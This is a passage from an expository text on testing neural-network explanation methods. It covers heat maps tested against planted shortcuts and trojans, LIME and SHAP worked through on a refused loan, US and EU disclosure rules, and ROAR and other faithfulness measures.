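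In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020) pasted every bird in their training data onto a sky and every dog onto a bamboo forest. The network trained on these images could tell empty skies from empty bamboo forests with 97% accuracy, so it had clearly learned the backgrounds. The team then compared the maps from 15 methods with an ideal map that marked only the background, using SSIM, the measure of visual similarity from the scrambled-weights experiments. Identical maps score 1. Thirteen methods scored between 0.44 and 0.70, and two variants of SmoothGrad scored below 0.08.

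A second ideal map, which weighted the background by the map that the same method produced for the background alone, reversed that result. All 15 methods scored between 0.78 and 0.98, and the best was VarGrad, one of the two that had done worst against the first ideal map. The second standard is easier to meet, since a method can do well on it just by treating the background the same way with and without an animal. Still, most of the methods marked the background by both standards.

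The team also asked 54 people to act as quality testers for a company selling dog-breed classifiers. They rated how likely they were to recommend each model, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). For a sound model, the median ratings were 4 with gradient maps, 4 with SmoothGrad and 3 with integrated gradients. For a model that relied on backgrounds, the medians were 2, 2 and 3, respectively. Most participants said the faulty model's maps did not mark what they expected, but some still recommended the model.

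In *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*, Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021) altered datasets so that they knew which features a model had to depend on. They tested heat maps and two kinds of text highlight, and found deficiencies in all of them. On images, the methods failed when the feature they had planted was not a visible object. They recommend that developers test any new method this way before anyone relies on it.

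Stephen Casper and colleagues used planted faults called trojans, in which a trigger, such as a small patch, makes a network give a particular wrong answer. *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools* (2023) describes 12 trojans of three types and a test of 16 attribution methods. The researchers measured the average difference between each heat map and a mask of the trigger. Most methods usually beat a simple edge detector, but only one consistently beat a blank map.

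That result is less damning than it sounds, because a blank map is hard to beat on this measure. Suppose the trigger covers 5% of the image. A blank map is wrong only there, so its average error is 0.05. A map that marks the trigger perfectly but gives every other pixel a faint 0.06 has a higher average error, 0.057, even though anyone looking at it would see the trigger at once.

A more serious limitation is that a heat map can mark a trigger only if the trigger is in the picture. The team also tested seven feature synthesis tools, which don't need an example of the trigger because they generate images that a network strongly associates with a class. These tools did better at finding the trojans, though the researchers say the tools have much room for improvement.

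### Shortcuts that nobody suspects

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) tested this limitation in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*. They imagined an engineer who receives a model for diagnosing arthritis and doesn't know that it relies on a hospital's tag. They planted three shortcuts, a tag, a pattern of stripes and a blurred background, in X-rays of hands and knees and photographs of dogs, and linked each shortcut to one class.

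To confirm that a model relied on a shortcut, the researchers added the cue to images that the model had assigned to other classes. They counted the model as faulty if more than 85% of these images switched to the class linked to the cue. They counted a model as normal if, for every cue and class, fewer than 10% switched.

The researchers then gave tagged images to both kinds of model and used SSIM, a measure of image similarity, to compare the heat maps with an ideal map that marked only the tag. A high SSIM is correct for the faulty models, which rely on the tag, but it is a false alarm for the normal models, which do not.

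| Method | Hand X-rays, faulty model | Hand X-rays, normal model | Dogs, faulty model | Dogs, normal model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 0.65 | 0.56 | 0.71 | 0.76 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.66 | 0.53 | 0.76 | 0.73 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.67 | 0.46 | 0.79 | 0.77 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.81 | 0.61 | 0.88 | 0.81 |

The maps marked the tag for both the faulty and the normal models. For dogs, the plain gradient matched the ideal map slightly better when the model did not use the tag. This may be because lettering has sharp edges, which several of these methods tend to highlight whatever the network has learned. An engineer who suspects that a network relies on a tag therefore can't confirm it from the heat map alone, and should also remove the tag and see whether the answer changes, as Lapuschkin's team did with the horses.

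An engineer who doesn't suspect the tag may examine only images without it. On such images, the faulty and normal models' maps had an SSIM of 0.32 to 0.42 for every method except guided backpropagation, which scored 0.64 to 0.75. As a rule of thumb, the researchers treat scores of 0.2 to 0.4 as weak similarity, so the maps did differ somewhat. But the engineer has no normal model for comparison, and nothing in the maps would suggest a tag.

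Blur was even harder to detect, and the methods did not reliably reveal it even on images that contained it. A heat map shows which parts of an image the model's score comes from, but not which property of those parts matters. This is less of a problem for a tag, which occupies one spot, so a mark there suggests what to remove. But a blurred background covers much of the picture, and a mark on it could mean that the model relies on its colour, its objects or its sharpness.

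Adebayo and colleagues also asked 200 people to rate dog-breed classifiers on the same five-point scale, and warned some of them about possible shortcuts. Without a warning, people gave the faulty model a median rating of 3 if they saw SmoothGrad maps and 4 if they saw no explanation. The maps may have raised some doubts, but not enough for people to reject the model. With a warning, the median rating from people who saw SmoothGrad maps was still 3.

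Only one group clearly rejected the faulty model, with a median of 2. Its members had received the warning and used TCAV, which measures how strongly a class depends on a concept that the user defines with example images. TCAV can test whether a model relies on a tag, but only if someone thinks of the tag first.

*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) is more optimistic, arguing that some kinds of explanation may be effective at revealing shortcuts that the user doesn't know about. It proposes a common measure of how well different kinds do this.

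### SpRAy on planted shortcuts

SpRAy seems better suited to finding unsuspected shortcuts, because it compares many pictures, including some with the cue and some without it. Delzer and Bender tested it on small datasets of 1,000 images, in which a shortcut agreed with the label 98% of the time. Their networks scored well on data with the same shortcut. One, trained to recognize smiles in pictures with a faint or bold watermark, was 94.0% accurate on such data but only 51.3% accurate when the watermark no longer predicted the label.

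Only 10 images in each class, such as smiling faces with a faint watermark, broke the pattern. These are the images that someone repairing the network most needs to find. The table shows how many images Delzer and Bender placed in each of these rare groups using SpRAy, and how many of them belonged there.

| Task | Shortcut | Correct in first class | Correct in second class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dark or bright square | Brightness of the background | 10 of 10 | 9 of 11 |
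| Not smiling or smiling | Boldness of a watermark | 6 of 30 | 7 of 12 |
| Healthy or cancerous tissue | Colour cast from the hospital | No usable groups | 8 of 11 |
| Not blond or blond | Gender | No usable groups | No usable groups |

The poor result for watermarks surprised the researchers, since a similar tag had been used to showcase SpRAy. They suggest that their version was harder because every picture had a watermark and only its boldness varied. The small number of exceptions probably also hurt the result, so SpRAy might do better on a larger dataset.

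Even these figures probably overstate how well the method works. Automatic clustering almost never gave usable groups, so the researchers tried many settings and then drew most of the groups by hand, already knowing what they were looking for. They doubt that someone without that knowledge could get the same results.

SpRAy also separated out a few tissue images with a black bar across them, all from the healthy class. Delzer and Bender had not planted the bar, and they treat it as a distraction from the colour cast. An engineer checking a real model would find the discovery useful, although they did not test whether the network's answers depended on the bar.

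They also compared ways to repair the networks. One method, RR-ClArC, penalizes a network for responding to the shortcut, but it requires a list of the images that contain the shortcut. On the smile task, it raised average accuracy across the four combinations of label and watermark from 51.3% to 68.7% with a correct list, but only to 57.0% with SpRAy's groups.

Counterfactual knowledge distillation did better, at 79.6%, and didn't need the groups. It uses a generative model to change each picture slightly until the network's answer flips. A teacher then checks whether the person's expression has changed. If only the watermark has changed, the edited picture goes into the training data with its original label. In practice the teacher would be a human expert, but in these experiments it was another network, trained on data without the shortcut. The method did not help on a second version of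 the tissue data, where accuracy stayed at 75.4%.

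## Reasons for a refused loan: LIME and SHAP

Gradient maps and LRP require access to a network's internal calculations. The popular alternatives LIME and SHAP need only its answers, so they work on any model that returns a score. Data scientists often use them on tables, such as records of loan applicants. In the United States, a lender that refuses a loan must tell the applicant the principal reasons. If a neural network made the decision, the lender needs a way to find those reasons. LIME and SHAP can produce different reasons for the same refusal, even when both are applied correctly.

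### One refused application

Suppose a network gives every applicant a risk score, and the lender refuses anyone who scores above 6. One applicant has a short credit history, high card balances, a late payment and many recent loan inquiries. The baseline is an approved applicant with none of these problems. Write 1 for a factor that has the refused applicant's value and 0 for one that has the baseline's value. The network's score is then

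s = 4 × history × balances + 3 × late payment + 2.5 × inquiries

The baseline scores 0 and the refused applicant scores 9.5. A short history and high balances together add 4 points, but neither adds any alone. The 4, 3 and 2.5 points come from an example by Shanklin and colleagues, who did not specify a cutoff.

### LIME: a simple model of one decision

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced LIME, short for local interpretable model-agnostic explanations. It explains one answer by fitting a surrogate model, a simple model that imitates the network for inputs close to the one in question:

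1. Make altered copies of the application, each with some factors switched to their baseline values.
2. Run the network on every copy and record its score.
3. Give each copy the weight exp(−D²/σ²), where D is its distance from the original application and σ sets how quickly the weight falls with distance.
4. Fit a linear model, g(z) = w₀ + Σᵢ wᵢzᵢ, where zᵢ is 1 or 0 for factor i. The best fit has the smallest weighted sum of squared differences between g(z) and the network's score.

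The fitted wᵢ are the attribution scores. If there are many factors, LIME first selects a few, so that the result is short enough to read.

Four factors have only 16 combinations, so LIME could try them all. If σ is set so that each switched factor divides a copy's weight by four, the fitted scores are 3.2 for history, 3.2 for balances, 3 for the late payment and 2.5 for inquiries. A lender who gives two reasons would name the short history and the high balances.

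The 3.2 is a weighted average, because a short history adds 4 points when balances are high and nothing when they are low. Copies with high balances have four times the weight of those with low balances, so they make up 80% of the total weight, and 80% of 4 is 3.2. If each switch only halved the weight, the average would be about 2.7, and the late payment would come first. If all copies had equal weight, the average would be 2, and the two main reasons would be the late payment and the inquiries. The choice of σ alone can therefore change which reasons the lender gives the applicant.

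Ribeiro and colleagues showed that LIME can expose a shortcut. They trained a classifier to tell online posts about Christianity from posts about atheism, and it was 94% accurate on new examples. For one post, LIME highlighted "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have nothing to do with either subject. The word "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were about atheism.

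They also described cases where LIME fails. On photographs, LIME switches whole patches between their original colours and grey, so it can't show that a classifier labels photographs "retro" because they are sepia. A linear surrogate may also fit badly if the network's score changes in a complicated way close to the input. Users can measure the fit on the altered copies, but a good fit doesn't determine which reasons to report. In the loan example, two surrogates fit fairly well but give different reasons for the refusal. The first, for which each switch quarters a copy's weight, accounts for 93% of the weighted variation in scores. The second, for which all copies count equally, accounts for 85%.

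### SHAP: dividing the score

SHAP, which Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, proposed, uses Shapley values, a rule from game theory for dividing a payoff among players. The Shapley value of factor i is

φᵢ = Σ_S [ |S|! (M − |S| − 1)! / M! ] · [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

Here M is the number of factors, S runs over every set of factors that leaves out i, and |S| is its size. The value v(S) is the model score when the factors in S have the applicant's values and the rest have the baseline's. The first bracket is the share of all orders in which exactly the factors in S come before i. The formula therefore averages the effect of adding factor i over all orders, which is the definition in *An unexpected unity among methods for interpreting model predictions* (2016).

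The bird function from earlier, min(1, x1 + x2), has two inputs, the beak and the wing. The calculation for the beak has two terms:

- If S is empty, its share of the orders is 0! · 1! / 2! = ½. Adding the beak raises the score from 0 to 1, a gain of 1.
- If S contains the wing, its share is 1! · 0! / 2! = ½. The score is already 1, so the gain is 0.

The beak's Shapley value is ½ · 1 + ½ · 0 = ½, and the wing's is the same.

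For the loan, history adds 4 points in the half of the orders where balances come first and nothing in the other half, so its value is 2. Balances also get 2, the late payment gets 3, and the inquiries get 2.5. The four values total 9.5, as completeness requires, while LIME's scores with the steeper weighting total 11.9. The two principal reasons are now the late payment and the inquiries, the two that LIME left out.

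Lundberg and Lee proved that Shapley values are the only additive scores that meet three conditions. The scores must satisfy completeness, and a factor that is absent from the input must get zero. The third condition is consistency, which means that if a factor contributes at least as much in one model as in another, whatever the other factors are, its score must be at least as high. LIME's usual settings violate completeness, consistency or both. These results are good reasons to use Shapley values to divide up a score, but they don't show that an applicant needs to know how the score divides. Later theorems also show limits on what SHAP can reveal about a model.

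Exact Shapley values require a score for every combination of factors. Four factors have 16 combinations, and 20 have more than a million. KernelSHAP, also by Lundberg and Lee, estimates the values from a sample of combinations. It fits a linear surrogate as LIME does, but with these weights:

weight = (M − 1) / [ C(M, k) · k · (M − k) ]

Here k is the number of factors with the applicant's values, and C(M, k) is the number of combinations of that size. For the loan, the weights of a single combination compare as follows:

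| Factors with the applicant's values | LIME, weight quartered at each switch | KernelSHAP |
|---|---|---|
| 4 (the refused applicant) | 1 | Infinite |
| 3 | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| 2 | 1/16 | 1/8 |
| 1 | 1/64 | 1/4 |
| 0 (the baseline) | 1/256 | Infinite |

The infinite weights force the surrogate to match the network exactly for both the refused applicant and the baseline, which guarantees completeness. LIME gives most weight to applications close to the refused one, whereas KernelSHAP weights those close to the baseline just as heavily. *Which Explanation Should I Choose?* (2022) treats KernelSHAP as one of a family of methods that approximate a network with a simple model. Each method is defined by the kind of simple model it uses, how it alters the input and how it measures error, and changing any of these can change the scores.

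### Compared with whom?

SHAP's answer also depends on the baseline. The table shows the Shapley values for the same refused applicant against four different approved ones.

| Problems the approved applicant has | Their score | History | Balances | Late payment | Inquiries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 2.5 |
| High balances | 0 | 4 | 0 | 3 | 2.5 |
| Late payment, inquiries | 5.5 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
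| High balances, late payment, inquiries | 5.5 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A problem that both applicants have does not count as a reason for the refusal, because it cannot explain why one was approved and the other refused. All four rows are correct answers to different questions.

Software often uses an average over many past applicants instead of a single baseline. One version fills in the missing factors with values from all applicants. The conditional version, which is how Lundberg and Lee originally defined SHAP, uses only applicants who share the values already known. Sarpong and Commey point out that the two versions agree only if the factors are independent of one another.

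The conditional version can even give credit to an input that the network does not use. Suppose the score is 3 for applicants with a late payment and 0 for everyone else. If 20% of all applicants and 60% of low-income applicants have a late payment, the average score is 0.6 overall and 1.8 for low-income applicants. For an applicant with both a low income and a late payment, income raises the expected score by 1.2 if it is added first and by 0 if it is added second. Its Shapley value is the average, 0.6, although changing the income on the form would never change the score.

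### How often methods disagree

Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, studied how common such conflicts are. They began by interviewing 25 data scientists at American technology and financial companies. Almost always, 22 of them used more than one method to explain a prediction, and 21 had often seen the methods disagree. The interviewees mostly cared about which factors ranked highest, in what order, and whether each counted for or against the answer. All but one thought the numerical scores from different methods could not be compared directly.

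The researchers turned these concerns into six measures. One of them, feature agreement, is the share of the top k factors that two explanations have in common. LIME (with the steeper weighting) and SHAP gave entirely different top two reasons for the refused loan, so their feature agreement is 0 for k = 2. Rank agreement is stricter because it only counts factors in the same position on both lists.

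One study compared LIME, KernelSHAP, the plain gradient, gradient times input, integrated gradients and SmoothGrad on four datasets. For a network trained on seven facts about criminal defendants, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods ranked the facts in partly opposite orders for multiple defendants. The methods generally disagreed more on a dataset that described loan applicants by 20 features. For a news article classifier, rank agreement on the top 11 words was below 0.1 for most pairs.

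On images, LIME and KernelSHAP agreed closely when they scored whole patches, with a feature agreement of 0.95. Integrated gradients and SmoothGrad scored individual pixels, and their rankings were almost uncorrelated, with a correlation of 0.001.

Explanation methods can disagree about even the simplest models. If a model's score is a weighted sum of independent factors, the plain gradient for a factor is its weight wᵢ, while SHAP gives wᵢ(xᵢ − average of xᵢ). For an applicant with exactly average income, SHAP gives income a value of 0 however large its weight is. Both values are exact, so disagreement alone doesn't show that either method is unfaithful. Disagreement may still grow with a model's complexity, as Krishna and colleagues suggest, because complex models are harder to approximate and each method may go wrong in its own way.

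The team also showed 25 people, about half from universities and half from companies, pairs of explanations for predictions about defendants. In 68% of responses, participants said the two explanations mostly or completely disagreed. They then said which one they would rely on, if either. They chose KernelSHAP most often, 66.7% of the time, and gradient times input least often, 7.0% of the time.

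Some participants preferred a method for its theory or because it was newer, and some said that LIME and SHAP were the usual methods for tables. About a third of the reasons they gave were that one result matched their intuition better. Choosing by intuition favours the more plausible explanation, so a lender who chose reasons for a refusal this way could easily miss a strange or discriminatory pattern in the model.

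Fourteen participants had encountered disagreements in their own work. Seven followed personal rules of thumb, such as using a favourite method, and five had no way to resolve the conflict. These 12 people make up the paper's headline figure of 86% who used arbitrary rules or didn't know what to do. The other two suggested measuring which explanation was more faithful.

### What lenders must disclose

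In the United States, a lender that refuses credit, or makes certain unfavourable changes to existing credit, must send an adverse action notice with the principal reasons. This duty dates from 1976 amendments to the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. Congress wanted it to discourage discrimination and to help applicants correct errors or improve their chances.

The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's (CFPB) official interpretation of these rules requires the reasons to "relate to and accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". Lenders don't have to explain how or why a factor hurt the applicant. The rules set no fixed number of reasons, but the CFPB considers more than four unlikely to help. Shanklin and colleagues add that, for scoring systems, the notice may include only factors that the system scored and may not leave out any principal reason. A lender using conditional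 SHAP could break this rule by citing income when its network never used it.

In May 2022 the CFPB issued a circular telling lenders that they had to give specific reasons for refusing a loan even if their model was too complex for them to identify those reasons accurately, according to *CFPB Circular 2022-03*, a summary by the law firm Greenberg Traurig. A later circular covered the use of sample forms. The bureau withdrew both on May 12, 2025, along with dozens of other documents, as its *Withdrawn Guidance* page shows. It said that it might reissue some of them, according to *Federal Regulatory Developments*, a bulletin from the law firm WBK.

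The withdrawal removed the bureau's explicit statement about algorithms, but the duty remains because it comes from the statute and the regulation. A new rule took effect on July 21, 2026. Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026) reports that it eliminates the "effects test", which could make a lending practice unlawful because of its unequal effects on different groups. Shanklin and colleagues note that the rule left the notice requirements and the ban on intentional discrimination in place. Accurate reasons still matter for detecting intentional discrimination, which a lender could otherwise hide behind an innocuous factor, and researchers have built models whose explanations look harmless to an auditor.

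European law gives people a right to more detail. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union considered the case of a woman who was refused a €10-a-month contract by a mobile phone company. The company had relied on an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. When she asked how the assessment worked, Dun & Bradstreet told her that it had given certain social and demographic data "equal weighting". An Austrian court found this explanation insufficient under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, and another asked the Court of Justice what Dun & Bradstreet had to disclose.

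A court-appointed expert had recommended giving her the data used, the mathematical formula, and the value it assigned to each of her factors. The Court ruled in February 2025 that the explanation must let a person understand which of their data the company used and how. Its press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), adds that an algorithm alone is not a sufficiently concise and intelligible explanation. A company that believes the information contains trade secrets must give it to a court or data protection authority, which decides how much the person may see. National law can't impose a blanket ban on access to trade secrets.

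The Court also suggested telling people how far a change in their data would have led to a different result. Neither LIME's scores nor SHAP's reliably provide this. With low balances, the refused applicant would score 5.5 and get the loan. But subtracting LIME's 3.2 for balances from 9.5 gives 6.3, and subtracting SHAP's 2 gives 7.5. Both are above the cutoff of 6, wrongly implying that the loan would still be refused. The lender can find the correct score by running the network again with the balances changed.

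### A bank's proposed procedure

Shanklin and colleagues examined a procedure that researchers at the American bank Wells Fargo proposed for choosing the reasons in a notice. The bank later filed a patent application for it. The procedure has three steps:

1. Group related features into factors that an applicant can understand. Several measures of credit history might become one factor, for example.
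2. Use Shapley values to divide the difference between the refused applicant's score and that of an approved reference profile.
3. Report the factors with the largest values.

Shanklin and colleagues find good support for using a reference profile that the lender would only just approve as the baseline. The notice explains why the lender refused the loan instead of approving it, so an approved profile is the natural comparison. Choosing one near the cutoff shows where the applicant fell short of the actual standard. One of the regulation's example methods compares applicants with those at or slightly above the passing score. The bank's procedure allows such a profile, although its published illustration uses a more favourable one, with each feature at the 75th percentile.

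The regulation supports using a profile near the cutoff but doesn't require it, because its other example uses the average of all applicants. Choosing a profile near the cutoff also doesn't fully determine the reasons. In the baseline table, two approved applicants score 5.5, just below the cutoff. Comparing the refused applicant with one of them attributes the refusal equally to history and balances, while comparing with the other attributes it entirely to history.

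The law gives less guidance on how to treat factors that matter only in combination. Splitting their joint effect avoids counting the same 4 points in full for both history and balances. But the notice doesn't report points, so the law doesn't specifically require a fair division of them. It requires the principal reasons, and doesn't define these as the factors with the largest shares.

The split can also keep a notice from helping applicants find errors. With the problem-free baseline, a two-reason notice lists the late payment and the inquiries. If the high balances are a reporting mistake, correcting them would lower the score by 4 points, more than correcting either listed factor, but the notice gives the applicant no reason to check them.

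Ranking factors by what happens when each one changes alone would solve this problem but create another. Shanklin and colleagues describe a penalty that applies if either of two factors is bad. When both are bad, fixing only one leaves the penalty in place, so neither gets any credit, as with the beak and the wing under ablation. They conclude that a lender must justify its ranking by the purpose of the notice, and they offer no general rule to replace Shapley values.

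The reasons can also change with how the features are grouped, which their analysis takes as given. If the bank combined history and balances into one factor, that factor would get all 4 points and come first. The number of reasons in the notice matters too. A notice with four reasons would name all four of this applicant's problems under either LIME or SHAP, but a lender whose model uses dozens of factors would still have to choose which ones to list.

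## Removing the highlighted pixels and retraining: the ROAR experiment

When two explanation methods disagree, a user needs a way to tell which is more faithful. The simplest test is ablation, which deletes the pixels that a heat map highlights. If the network relied on those pixels, its score should drop quickly.

But the score can fall because deleting pixels removes evidence, or because it produces a picture unlike any in the network's training data. A network may misclassify a goldfinch covered in grey specks because it wasn't trained on images like that, even though enough of the bird is still visible. Researchers call this the out-of-distribution problem.

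Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) measured the size of this problem in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*. Their ResNet-50 classifier recognized 76.7% of ordinary ImageNet test photographs, but only 0.5% after they replaced a random 90% of the pixels in each photograph with the average colour. When they trained a new network on photographs damaged in the same way, it recognized 63.5%. So about 63 of the 76 points lost came from the first network's unfamiliarity with damaged pictures, and the other 13 came from the missing pixels.

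### Remove and retrain

Their test, called ROAR (for "remove and retrain"), makes the damage familiar:

1. Train a network, and use the explanation method to make a heat map for every training and test image.
2. In every image, replace the top-ranked 10% of pixels with the average colour.
3. Train a new network from scratch on the altered training images, and measure its accuracy on the altered test images.
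4. Do the same for 30%, 50%, 70% and 90% of the pixels, training five networks each time.

The more accuracy falls, the better the method. Hooker and colleagues added two controls that don't use the network: a random ranking of the pixels and a Sobel filter, a simple edge detector. A useful method should lower accuracy more than either control does.

The ROAR experiment tested 18 ways of ranking pixels on ImageNet, Birdsnap (photographs of bird species) and Food 101 (photographs of dishes). The table shows the retrained networks' accuracy, in percent, with 90% of the pixels removed.

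| Ranking | ImageNet | Birdsnap | Food 101 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing removed | 76.7 | 66.7 | 84.5 |
| Random | 63.5 | 38.1 | 68.4 |
| Edge detector | 65.9 | 44.3 | 69.6 |
| Plain gradient | 66.8 | 56.1 | 78.4 |
| Integrated gradients | 68.2 | 60.3 | 80.9 |
| Guided backpropagation | 70.4 | 59.8 | 75.7 |
| SmoothGrad-Squared | 11.1 | 12.4 | 8.3 |
| VarGrad | 10.4 | 9.2 | 15.7 |

Removing the pixels that the three basic methods ranked highest did less harm than removing pixels at random. Ordinary SmoothGrad was no improvement on the plain gradient. On Birdsnap, the new networks were still 65.0% accurate without the 90% of pixels that it ranked highest, almost as good as with whole pictures. (The basic methods did not lose everywhere. With only the top 10% removed, guided backpropagation was slightly ahead of random on all three datasets.)

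Only two variants, SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad, clearly beat choosing pixels at random. Like SmoothGrad, both compute the slopes for several noisy copies of the image. SmoothGrad-Squared squares each slope before averaging, and VarGrad takes the variance of the slopes across the copies. If the slopes average about zero, the two calculations are nearly the same.

Squaring also discards the sign of each score, and keeping the sign helps explain why the basic methods did worse than random. Hooker and colleagues ranked pixels from the most positive score to the most negative. After they removed 90%, only the pixels with the most negative scores remained, and these may well lie on the object. When the researchers squared the scores first, so that only their size counted, all three basic methods did slightly better than random. Squaring alone doesn't explain the much larger gains of SmoothGrad-Squared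 and VarGrad, and the researchers left that question open.

### A different network

ROAR measures the accuracy of networks trained after the method made its heat maps. A reviewer for NeurIPS 2019, which published the paper, objected that ROAR therefore doesn't test whether a map is faithful to the original network. The reviewer also asked what would happen to a map that correctly exposed a shortcut.

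For the horse classifier that relied on a copyright tag, a faithful heat map marks the tag. If researchers delete the tags and retrain, the new classifier can learn to recognize the horses themselves, so accuracy may hardly fall and the map will score poorly on ROAR. A map that marked both the tag and the horse would score better, even though the original classifier ignored the horse. *GANMEX* (2020) describes ROAR as more a measure of how well a method finds a dataset's key features.

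Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that the retrained network is not the original one. They argue that if accuracy falls, the removed pixels were very probably informative to the original network too. If accuracy doesn't fall, either the pixels were uninformative or others carried the same information. When information is redundant, they expect accuracy to drop suddenly once the last copy is removed, which is one reason for testing several levels of removal.

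They checked the procedure on artificial data, where each example was a list of 16 numbers:

x = a · z/10 + d · η + ε/10

The label depends only on whether z is positive, and only the first four entries of a are nonzero, so only four of the 16 numbers contain information about the label. The term d · η adds a shared disturbance to all 16, and ε adds a little independent noise. Hooker and colleagues then tested the worst possible ranking, with the 12 uninformative numbers at the top. As they removed numbers in that order, accuracy fell quickly without retraining, as if the ranking were good, but with retraining it stayed level until all 12 were gone.

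The researchers take this as a success for ROAR, but it also illustrates the reviewer's objection. Their model was a least-squares fit, which gives the 12 numbers weight because they reveal the disturbance, allowing the model to subtract it from the other four. Deleting the 12 numbers disrupts the original model's calculation, but a retrained model can cancel the disturbance using the four informative numbers alone. ROAR correctly shows that the task doesn't require the 12 numbers, even though the original model used them.

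### Why blurry maps do well

A map may also do well in ROAR partly because it is smooth. *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) later applied ROAR to small photographs. Accuracy did not fall for integrated gradients or guided backpropagation until 70% of the pixels had been removed, while Grad-CAM did very well. The researchers suspected that Grad-CAM benefited from its smooth maps. When they smoothed their own method's maps, its results became similar to Grad-CAM's.

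Song, Cha and Seo (2023), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, tested this directly with two random rankings on CUB-200, a collection of bird photographs. One removed scattered pixels, and the other a single rectangle of the same total area. With half of each picture gone, retrained networks were 71.0% accurate when the missing pixels were scattered and 28.2% accurate when they formed a rectangle. With 90% gone, the figures were 62.0% and 5.3%. A missing pixel usually resembles its neighbours, so scattered gaps remove little information, whereas a rectangle can hide the whole bird.

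Neither ranking contains any information about a network. A large fall in accuracy may therefore reflect only the shape of the removed area, which makes it weaker evidence than Hooker and colleagues suggest. SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad tended to remove whole objects, so shape could explain part of their lead.

Song and colleagues then blurred finished heat maps with a filter that had no access to the image or the network. Blurring improved the average ROAR result in 76 of 81 comparisons. Yet it cannot have made the maps more informative about the network, by a theorem known as the data processing inequality:

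I(Z; k(A) | X) ≤ I(Z; A | X)

Here A is the map, k is the blurring, X is the image, and Z stands for the network and the explanation method. I is mutual information, which measures how much one quantity reveals about another.

In an extreme case, a method can get a perfect ROAR result even though its maps contain no information about the network. Suppose every image has two pixels and the label is the value of pixel 1. A procedure that discards the heat map and always marks pixel 1 will get a perfect result, because the remaining pixel reveals nothing about the label. But its map is the same for every network.

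The same bias affects ROAD, a variant of ROAR that other researchers designed to fix a different information leak. If a heat map traces a bird exactly, deleting the marked pixels leaves a bird-shaped hole, and a retrained network can learn to recognize the hole. ROAD fills the gaps with noisy values estimated from nearby pixels. Blurring the heat maps still improved the result in 78 of 81 comparisons. Song and colleagues recommend reporting how smooth each method's maps are alongside its results, rather than abandoning either test.

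### Measures that keep the original network

Retraining is expensive, and most faithfulness measures avoid it by querying the original network with altered inputs. Write s(x) for the model score. Deletion and insertion curves follow the score as parts disappear or appear in order of rank, over K steps:

- Deletion = (1/K) Σₖ s(x without its top k parts). Lower is better.
- Insertion = (1/K) Σₖ s(only the top k parts of x). Higher is better.

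Jay DeYoung and colleagues proposed two measures for a set of words selected from a text. Researchers have since adapted the idea to the source sentences behind a chatbot's statement.

- Comprehensiveness = s(x) − s(x without R). Higher is better, because the answer should depend on the marked words.
- Sufficiency = s(x) − s(R alone). Lower is better, because the marked words should support the answer by themselves.

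Infidelity, from Chih-Kuan Yeh and colleagues, treats the attribution scores φᵢ as predictions. It subtracts a change I from the input and compares the fall that the scores predict with the actual one:

- Infidelity = average over I of (Σᵢ φᵢIᵢ − [s(x) − s(x − I)])². Lower is better.

If a word's attribution score is 0.3 and removing the word lowers the model score by 0.1, for example, the squared error is 0.04.

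A widely used method can do well on one of these measures and badly on another. In *Beyond Output Faithfulness*, Zhang and Mcmillan (2025) tested several methods with a ResNet-50 on ImageNet. Integrated gradients had the best deletion score (0.065) and the worst insertion score (0.154) of all the methods compared, while Grad-CAM scored 0.139 on deletion and 0.563 on insertion. The likely reason is that integrated gradients marks scattered pixels. Deleting them damages the picture in many places, which lowers the network's score quickly, but inserting them alone gives the network almost nothing recognizable.

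Zhang and Mcmillan also searched for the maps with the highest insertion scores. These maps scored 0.849, far above Grad-CAM, but they looked like noise, and the same procedure marked evidence on blank images. The researchers then restricted the search so that the network's internal activity stayed close to what the original photograph produced. The false evidence on blank images almost disappeared, but insertion scores fell to between 0.56 and 0.63, so choosing a method by insertion score alone would favor the noise-like maps.

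### Three measures, three winners

Such conflicts would remain even if damaged inputs caused no trouble. Shanklin and colleagues prove this with a model that has four inputs, A, B, C and D. Rescaled to probabilities, its scores are:

| Inputs present | Model score |
|---|---|
| All four | 1.00 |
| All but A | 0.40 |
| All but B | 0.85 |
| All but C | 0.90 |
| All but D | 0.95 |
| A and B | 0.05 |
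| B and C | 0.35 |
| C and D | 0.30 |
| A and D | 0.25 |

Suppose one highlight marks B and C, and another marks C and D. B and C alone give 0.35, so their sufficiency is 1.00 − 0.35 = 0.65. C and D alone give 0.30, for a sufficiency of 0.70. Lower sufficiency is better, so B and C score better on this measure. Removing B and C leaves a score of 0.25, so their comprehensiveness is 1.00 − 0.25 = 0.75. Removing C and D leaves 0.05, for a comprehensiveness of 0.95. Higher comprehensiveness is better, so C and D score better on that measure.

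A third explanation gives each input exactly the amount that the score loses when that input alone disappears. Its infidelity for single removals is zero, yet it comes last on both of the other measures:

| Attribution scores for A, B, C, D | Top two | Infidelity | Sufficiency | Comprehensiveness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60, 0.15, 0.10, 0.05 | A, B | 0 | 0.95 | 0.70 |
| 0.10, 0.20, 0.15, 0.05 | B, C | 0.064 | 0.65 | 0.75 |
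| 0.10, 0.05, 0.20, 0.15 | C, D | 0.070 | 0.70 | 0.95 |

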